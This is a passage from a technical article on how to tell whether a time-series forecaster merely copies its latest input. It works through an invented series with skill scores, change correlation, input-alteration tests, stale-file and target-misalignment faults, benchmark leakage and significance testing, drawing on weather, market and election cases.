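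A model that only copies the market price cannot make a profit on a prediction market, because a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to buy or sell.

The 2026 US Senate elections show how a few departures can decide the result. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared its forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote with prices on Polymarket. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, a skill of 0.15. The Democrat won in each of these four races:

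| Race | Polymarket's chance of a Democratic win | Superforecasters' chance | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 43% | 52% | 0.095 |
| Ohio | 74% | 85% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 75% | 84% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 53% | 55% | 0.018 |

The superforecasters' total gain over all 16 races was about 0.24. These four races account for roughly four fifths of it, and Iowa alone for two fifths. The totals assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided when Good Judgment published them. A Republican win there would have raised both Brier scores, to 0.108 and 0.130.

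In all four races, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher probability than the market price did. Results in different states on the same night tend to move together, so the superforecasters' gain may come from a single correct judgement about the national mood.

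## The checks compared on one worked example

The checks in the preceding cases worked on different data, so it is hard to compare their verdicts. An invented series makes this possible, because its rule is known and so is the right verdict on each forecaster. The series has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and each new value follows from the last:

next value = 0.9 × latest value + signal + noise

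The signal has a variance of 0.05 and the noise 0.14, and both are drawn independently at each step. The previous value contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the total variance stays at 0.81 + 0.05 + 0.14 = 1 and the series is stationary, with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9. A forecaster can know the signal in advance, as a power company knows the date of a public holiday, but nobody can know the noise in advance.

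The copier returns the latest value. Damped persistence returns 0.9 times the latest value. The noisy copier adds a random number with a variance of 0.01 to the latest value, as a poorly trained network might. The genuine forecaster adds the signal to 0.9 times the latest value, which is the best possible forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | R² | Skill against persistence | Change correlation | Change ratio |
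|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Damped persistence | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Noisy copier | 0.21 | 0.79 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Genuine forecaster | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

All four forecasters have R² scores between 0.79 and 0.86, although only one of them can predict future changes beyond a drift towards the average.

### Change correlation and the change ratio

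The change correlation, also used for the storm forecasts, is the correlation between the predicted and actual changes from the latest value. The change ratio is the root-mean-square predicted change divided by the root-mean-square actual change.

For the genuine forecaster, the predicted change is −0.1 times the latest value plus the signal, and its variance is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. The actual change is the predicted change plus the noise, and its variance is 0.20. The covariance of the two changes is 0.06, so their correlation is 0.06/√(0.06 × 0.20), or 0.55. The copier's predicted changes have no variance, so its change correlation is undefined. Some software returns zero for this and some returns an error, so it is safer to look at the change ratio first.

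The two numbers together determine the skill against persistence. With r for the change correlation and q for the change ratio, and changes that average zero:

skill = 2rq − q²

For a given r, skill peaks at r², when q equals r. The noisy copier and damped persistence both have a change ratio of 0.22, but the noisy copier's changes are unrelated to the real ones and lower its skill by 0.05. The formula can also identify a forecaster whose predicted changes are informative but badly scaled. If the genuine forecaster exaggerated its predicted changes until q was 1.5, its change correlation would stay at 0.55 but its skill would fall to −0.61. Shrinking the changes until q equaled r would restore the skill to 0.30.

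A positive change correlation does not prove that a forecaster has outside information, since damped persistence has one of 0.22. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) describes a more extreme case, from tests of general-purpose forecasting models on futures contracts for two US share indices. One measure was the rank correlation between the forecasts made within a single day and the returns that followed. A trivial rule that always forecasts a move back towards the average scored 0.35 at 30 minutes. When Upadhyay gave the returns random signs, which removes any predictable direction, about 95% of that correlation remained.

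The correlation arises because the measure compares each price with others from the same day, including later ones. The day's highest price, for example, cannot be followed by a higher one that day. On a pure random walk with twelve forecasts a day, a rule that forecasts lower returns at higher prices has an expected correlation of roughly 0.34, close to the published figure.

The remedy is to subtract damped persistence instead of the latest value. In the worked example, the genuine forecaster then has a correlation of 0.51 with the part of the outcome that damped persistence misses. The correlation is 0 for the copier and the noisy copier, and undefined for damped persistence itself.

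### Two tests that flag the best possible forecast

Two of the checks appear to test for copying. Kosma and colleagues' mimicking test flags a model whose forecasts are closer to the latest value than to the outcome. A lagged-correlation test flags one whose forecasts correlate more strongly with the latest value than with the outcome.

| Forecaster | Error against the outcome | Distance from the latest value (mean squared) | Correlation with the latest value | Correlation with the outcome |
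|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Damped persistence | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Noisy copier | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| Genuine forecaster | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Both tests flag all four forecasters, including one that nobody could improve on. The tests also give the same result for any best estimate on a stationary series. Its correlation is √R² with the outcome and ρ/√R² with the latest value. The second is larger whenever R² is below ρ, which means the error is above 1 − ρ, half the copier's error. A best estimate therefore fails the lagged-correlation test exactly when its skill against persistence is below 0.5, which is also the threshold for the mimicking test. The genuine forecaster would pass only if the signal's variance were above 0.09.

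Time warping has a similar weakness, as the storm forecasts showed.

### Altering the inputs

Changing a numerical model's inputs and watching its output is a more direct way to find out what it relies on. In the example, adding 1 to the latest value moves the copier's forecast by 1 and the genuine forecaster's by 0.9, which barely distinguishes the two. Changing the signal, however, changes only the genuine forecaster's forecast.

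The same test can measure accuracy. The table gives the mean squared error when an input comes from the right time and when it comes from another time chosen at random.

| Forecaster | All inputs correct | Latest value swapped | Signal swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Damped persistence | 0.19 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| Noisy copier | 0.21 | 2.01 | 0.21 |
| Genuine forecaster | 0.14 | 1.76 | 0.24 |

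Swapping the latest value makes every forecast much worse because that value carries most of the information, so a large change there is not evidence of copying. The evidence is in the last column, where three of the forecasters show no change. Swapping the signal makes the genuine forecaster worse than the copier, because the genuine forecaster then adds a wrong signal to a good starting point.

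Real models complicate the test in three ways. First, other inputs, such as the previous value or a moving average, often carry information about the latest value. Qian and Qian (2026), in *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?*, note that nearby lags and past outputs can replace part of the same predictive signal, so a network's forecast may barely change when only the latest value does. Raising all the recent values by the same amount avoids this problem. Second, a sudden jump in one input can be unlike anything in the training data, so values taken from similar situations are a fairer test than arbitrary ones. Third, a model can respond to an input that doesn't improve its forecasts, so the error matters as well as the size of the response.

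An error in the input data can help show whether a model copies its input. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes temperatures over Ethiopia that were sometimes about 3 degrees too warm at 06:00 UTC in ERA5, the weather record that supplies GraphCast's starting maps. The study compared GraphCast's forecasts for 12:00 UTC on days with and without the error. A model that copied its input would have carried the full error forward. GraphCast's forecasts shifted systematically, but by little compared with the error, so it must have based most of the later temperature on something else. However, the error was also in GraphCast's training data, so the model may have learned to give less weight to 06:00 UTC temperatures in that area.

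*Investigations into the Reaction of the Pangu ML Weather Model* (Buttery, 2026) changed the whole starting map. It started Pangu-Weather, which was trained on ERA5, from the UK Met Office's own analysis, which differs from ERA5 by fixed amounts in particular places. A model that copied its input would preserve those differences indefinitely. Pangu-Weather's forecasts at first moved closer to ERA5 as the fixed differences shrank, and later moved away as the weather systems diverged. Its six-hour steps removed the fixed differences better than its 24-hour steps.

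### Old files served as new forecasts

A fault in the software around the model can also produce a copied forecast. If a program cannot find the newest file, it may return the last one it has, which will look realistic because it is real weather from an earlier time.

Tomorrow.io, a weather data company, recorded such a night in *Delay in HRRR Forecast Updates for CONUS (18–48h Lead Times), Upstream Issue* (2025). A midnight run of a US weather model arrived late, so the company's forecasts for 18 to 48 hours ahead used the previous run, while those for the first 18 hours were current. The company's *Widespread realtime and forecast data outage* (2025) describes a larger failure that September, after which engineers had to clear stale data from the system.

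Accuracy scores do not readily reveal a fault like this. Suppose the genuine forecaster in the worked example still runs, but users receive its forecast from one step earlier. The squared error rises from 0.14 to 0.31. That gives an R² of 0.69, which many readers would accept, but the skill against persistence is −0.56.

An equality test finds the fault without waiting for outcomes. It compares every new forecast file, value by value, with the last observation and with the previous forecast for the same times, and raises an alarm if too many values match. Some matches are normal, since rain is often exactly zero and so is sunlight at night, so the alarm limit should be based on files known to be good. The test should also compare the time stamp of the newest input with the time the forecast was issued.

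Checking for exact equality misses the noisy copier, and adding a tolerance helps only up to a point. The same problem arises in *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of artificial time series, when checking for series that a generator has copied from its training data. The check measures the distance from each generated stretch to the closest training stretch. Copies with added noise of up to 0.25 standard deviations stood out clearly, but copies with noise of 0.5 were within the normal spread. In the worked example, the noisy copier and damped persistence are both typically 0.1 from the latest value, so any tolerance wide enough to catch one also flags the other.

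The choice of locations to monitor also matters. Pirate Weather's *Incident Reports* describe an indexing fault on 8 March 2026 that placed the first hour of the day in the previous day wherever daylight saving time applied. The service's monitoring missed it because it checked places where the fault did not occur. The fault produced missing values, so requests failed visibly. A similar fault that returned the neighbouring hour's temperature would have been much harder to notice.

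### Targets out of line by one step

If a program compares each forecast with the latest value instead of the next one, a forecaster that copies the latest value gets a perfect score. The table shows how this fault affects the four forecasters.

| Forecaster | R² against the right target | R² against a target one step too early |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Damped persistence | 0.81 | 0.99 |
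| Noisy copier | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Genuine forecaster | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The best forecaster now ranks last. If the same fault affects training, the network will learn to copy its input, and its test scores will look excellent.

Language models are vulnerable to this fault because they train by predicting the next token, so their targets are the input text shifted by one token. Lightrun's *Different result in AutoModelForCausalLM*, a copy of a software bug report, shows that two models in the same widely used library handled this shift differently. One shifted the targets itself before calculating the loss, and the other expected them to be shifted already. A developer who gives unshifted targets to the second kind trains the model to repeat the token it has just read. Shifting the targets twice trains a model to skip a token.

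Baselines can also use future data by mistake. If a seasonal copy forecasts each hour with the value 24 hours earlier, its forecast for 30 hours ahead uses a value from six hours in the future. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) calculates that a careless version of this baseline copies future data for 93% of its outputs when it forecasts 336 hours. On one hourly data set, the faulty version appeared to reduce squared error by 15%, while the correct version, which repeats the last full day, raised it by 6%. The researchers noticed the fault when an automatic search for the best copying interval chose two hours for every smooth series. With the faulty indexing, that interval copies a value from just before each target.

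*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault of this kind in a public benchmark. The paper examines four data sets used to test forecasts such as how a person's listening will divide among music genres. On three of them, the documentation says that each day's label describes the following week. Wang and colleagues found that it describes a single day about five days later, and that the benchmark gives the label to the model straight after its date. A method that repeats the latest label therefore copies a day that is still about four days in the future. On the fourth data set, which covers yearly trade, models received the whole year's transactions before forecasting that year's totals, so a simple counter that learns nothing scored perfectly.

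When Wang and colleagues released each label only after the day it describes, methods that reuse past labels lost 3% to 17% of their score. Their advantage over methods that use the raw events nearly disappeared on two data sets and reversed on a third.

The alignment test needs only the labels and the events. It compares each label with the events of every day from eight days before the label's date to eight days after. Because habits persist, the similarity is positive on all of these days, but it peaks on the day the label actually describes. A sharper sign is that every labelled person has at least one event on the right day, because a label exists only for a person who was active that day.

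Three other alignment tests suit ordinary forecasts:

- On a stationary series, the copier's R² should equal 2ρ − 1, with ρ calculated separately from the raw data. In the example that is 0.80, so a copier that scores near 1 is being compared with its own input.
- On a series of independent random numbers, the copier should have an R² of about −1, and no forecaster should stay above 0. One that does is seeing the future.
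- If someone changes all the data after the moment of the forecast, the forecast should not move.

The first test must use the raw data. Surazhsky and colleagues point out that their own control, a copier scored as though it were a model, cannot show that the copier copies the right frame, because the control and the reference use the same array and would match even if both were wrong.

### Whether a margin over persistence is real

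The Diebold–Mariano test is the usual test for comparing two forecasts. For each time step, it takes the difference between the forecasts' losses, such as their squared errors. It then divides the average difference by its standard error, and a result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Neighbouring differences may be correlated, so the test calculates the standard error from the long-run variance. This is the ordinary variance of the differences plus twice the sum of their covariances at one step apart, two steps apart and so on. In practice, the sum has to stop after a limited number of steps, usually with weights that decline to zero.

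If the signal and noise are normally distributed, the rule gives both variances in the worked example. The table lists the approximate number of steps needed for an 80% chance of a significant result, calculated as 7.84 times the variance divided by the squared margin.

| Comparison | Average margin | Steps needed, correlation ignored | Steps needed, correlation included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine forecaster against the copier | 0.06 | 89 | 85 |
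| Damped persistence against the copier | 0.01 | 612 | 181 |
| Genuine forecaster against climatology | 0.86 | 21 | 198 |

In the last row, climatology has seven times the genuine forecaster's error, but proving that the forecaster is better takes a test more than twice as long as proving its small gain over the copier. Climatology's errors are the series' departures from average, which last for many steps, so even a long test contains few separate departures. The differences in error have an autocorrelation of 0.81 from one step to the next, and about nine steps give as much information as one independent step. The copier's errors are the changes in the series, which are almost uncorrelated. In the middle row, the correlations happen to be negative, so ignoring them makes the test too cautious.

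Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that this is general. The more persistent the differences, the harder it is to detect that a good forecast beats a poor one, and it may be easier to separate two forecasts of similar quality. They compared a simple regression forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, and the test could not separate them even at short horizons where the constant was less accurate. When the differences are close to a random walk, the test instead finds significant differences in accuracy that do not exist. They suggest checking whether the differences are close to a random walk before using the test.

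The simplest alternative is to resample whole blocks of time, as Upadhyay did with trading days and the robot studies did with episodes and videos. Each block must last longer than the correlation, and there must be enough blocks.

Upadhyay's design also deals with testing many models at once. Before looking at the test data, Upadhyay fixed the smallest improvement that would count, a mean absolute error 0.5% below that of the no-change forecast, with an interval entirely below it. None of the 160 combinations of model, input, lead time and market achieved this, and all were significantly worse than no change. In a separate test, one model's ranking of 349 next-day returns on the Nasdaq contract looked promising, with a correlation of 0.116 and a p-value of 0.015, but the correlation was −0.008 on 119 later days.

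A statistically significant improvement can also mislead if it is measured against the wrong baseline. One of Upadhyay's models forecast the Nasdaq contract's volatility, the size of its price swings, with a loss 2.9% lower than a standard regression's (p ≈ 0.0001). But the model's input included a moving average of past swings, and that average alone beat the regression by 4.5%, so the model's forecast was slightly worse than one of its own inputs.

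When two forecasts have similar losses, small measurement errors can reverse their ranking. Qian and Qian prove that this cannot happen if the true margin is more than twice the largest error in measuring either forecast's loss. In 450,000 simulated comparisons, none of the 97,238 that met this condition ranked the candidates wrongly, while about 19% of the others did. In the worked example, damped persistence beats the copier by 0.01, so the ranking is guaranteed only if the error in measuring each loss is below 0.005.

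### When the skill is zero

When a model does no better than persistence, adding a known signal to the data can help show whether the problem is in the model or the series. Upadhyay kept the sizes of real price moves but changed their directions so that each move tended to repeat the direction of the last. When this pattern was strong, the models recovered part of the signal five minutes ahead and less of it 30 minutes ahead. The models therefore didn't fail on real returns because they were completely unable to use such a pattern.

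The experiment also showed that a test of that size can miss a weak signal. When the chance of repeating a direction was 55% or less, even a forecaster that knew the rule did not pass, so we can't conclude anything about a model from its failure in those cases.

### A procedure

The order below puts the cheap checks first, and the early steps can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Test the software before the model. Run the alignment tests, and compare new forecasts with old files.
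2. Score the copier on exactly the same cases as the model, and check its R² against 2ρ − 1 and its mean error against zero. The mean error is what gave away the faulty reference in the storm forecasts.
3. Add damped persistence and any change that the clock or calendar makes predictable, such as the sun's movement or the storm's current motion.
4. Report skill against the strongest of these references, with the errors themselves, for each lead time and each season or type of weather.
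5. Calculate the change ratio and the change correlation. If the ratio is larger than the correlation, shrink the predicted changes and score them again on new data.
6. Alter the inputs, first the latest values and then everything else. For a language model, withhold the price.
7. If the skill is near zero, plant a signal or look for another forecaster that does better with the same information.
8. Decide in advance what margin would matter, then test it on whole blocks of time, allowing for the number of models tried.

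A forecaster that must warn of sudden events needs one more step, a score for those events that counts false alarms.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² or correlation of levels | Forecasts far from the outcome | Copiers of slowly changing series, such as share prices | Honest forecasts of share returns |
| Skill against persistence | Exact and noisy copiers | Damped persistence, and solar models that know only the time of day | A realistic simulation of an uncertain future |
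| Change correlation | Noisy copiers | Drift towards average, and predicted changes that are too large | An ideal forecast of a random walk, where it is undefined |
| Mimicking test and lagged correlation | Copiers and near-copiers | Inaccurate forecasts that stray far from both values | Any best estimate with skill below 0.5 |
| Time warping | Storm forecasts that arrive late | Early forecasts, if the rule allows only delays | Honest forecasts of storms that the data could not foretell |
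| Ramp scores | Large swings at the wrong time | Flat solar forecasts | A correct ramp that comes slightly late |
| A copier row in the results table | World models that do worse than the previous frame | Faults shared by the model and the copier | Models whose images suffer only from a poor decoder |
| Withholding the price or latest value | Language models that depend on the price | Systems that find or estimate the value some other way | Good forecasters that use the price sensibly |
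| Altering the inputs | Plain and damped persistence | Copiers that read the level from neighbouring inputs | Models whose other inputs carry no information |
| Equality test | Old files and exact copies | Noisy and damped copies | Quantities that stay the same, such as zero rain |
| Alignment tests | Shifted targets and leaked future data | Faults that occur only in live use | Series whose average or variance drifts, when compared with 2ρ − 1 |
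| Significance test on blocks | Margins due to chance | Small real gains in short tests, and weak references | Differences more persistent than the blocks are long |
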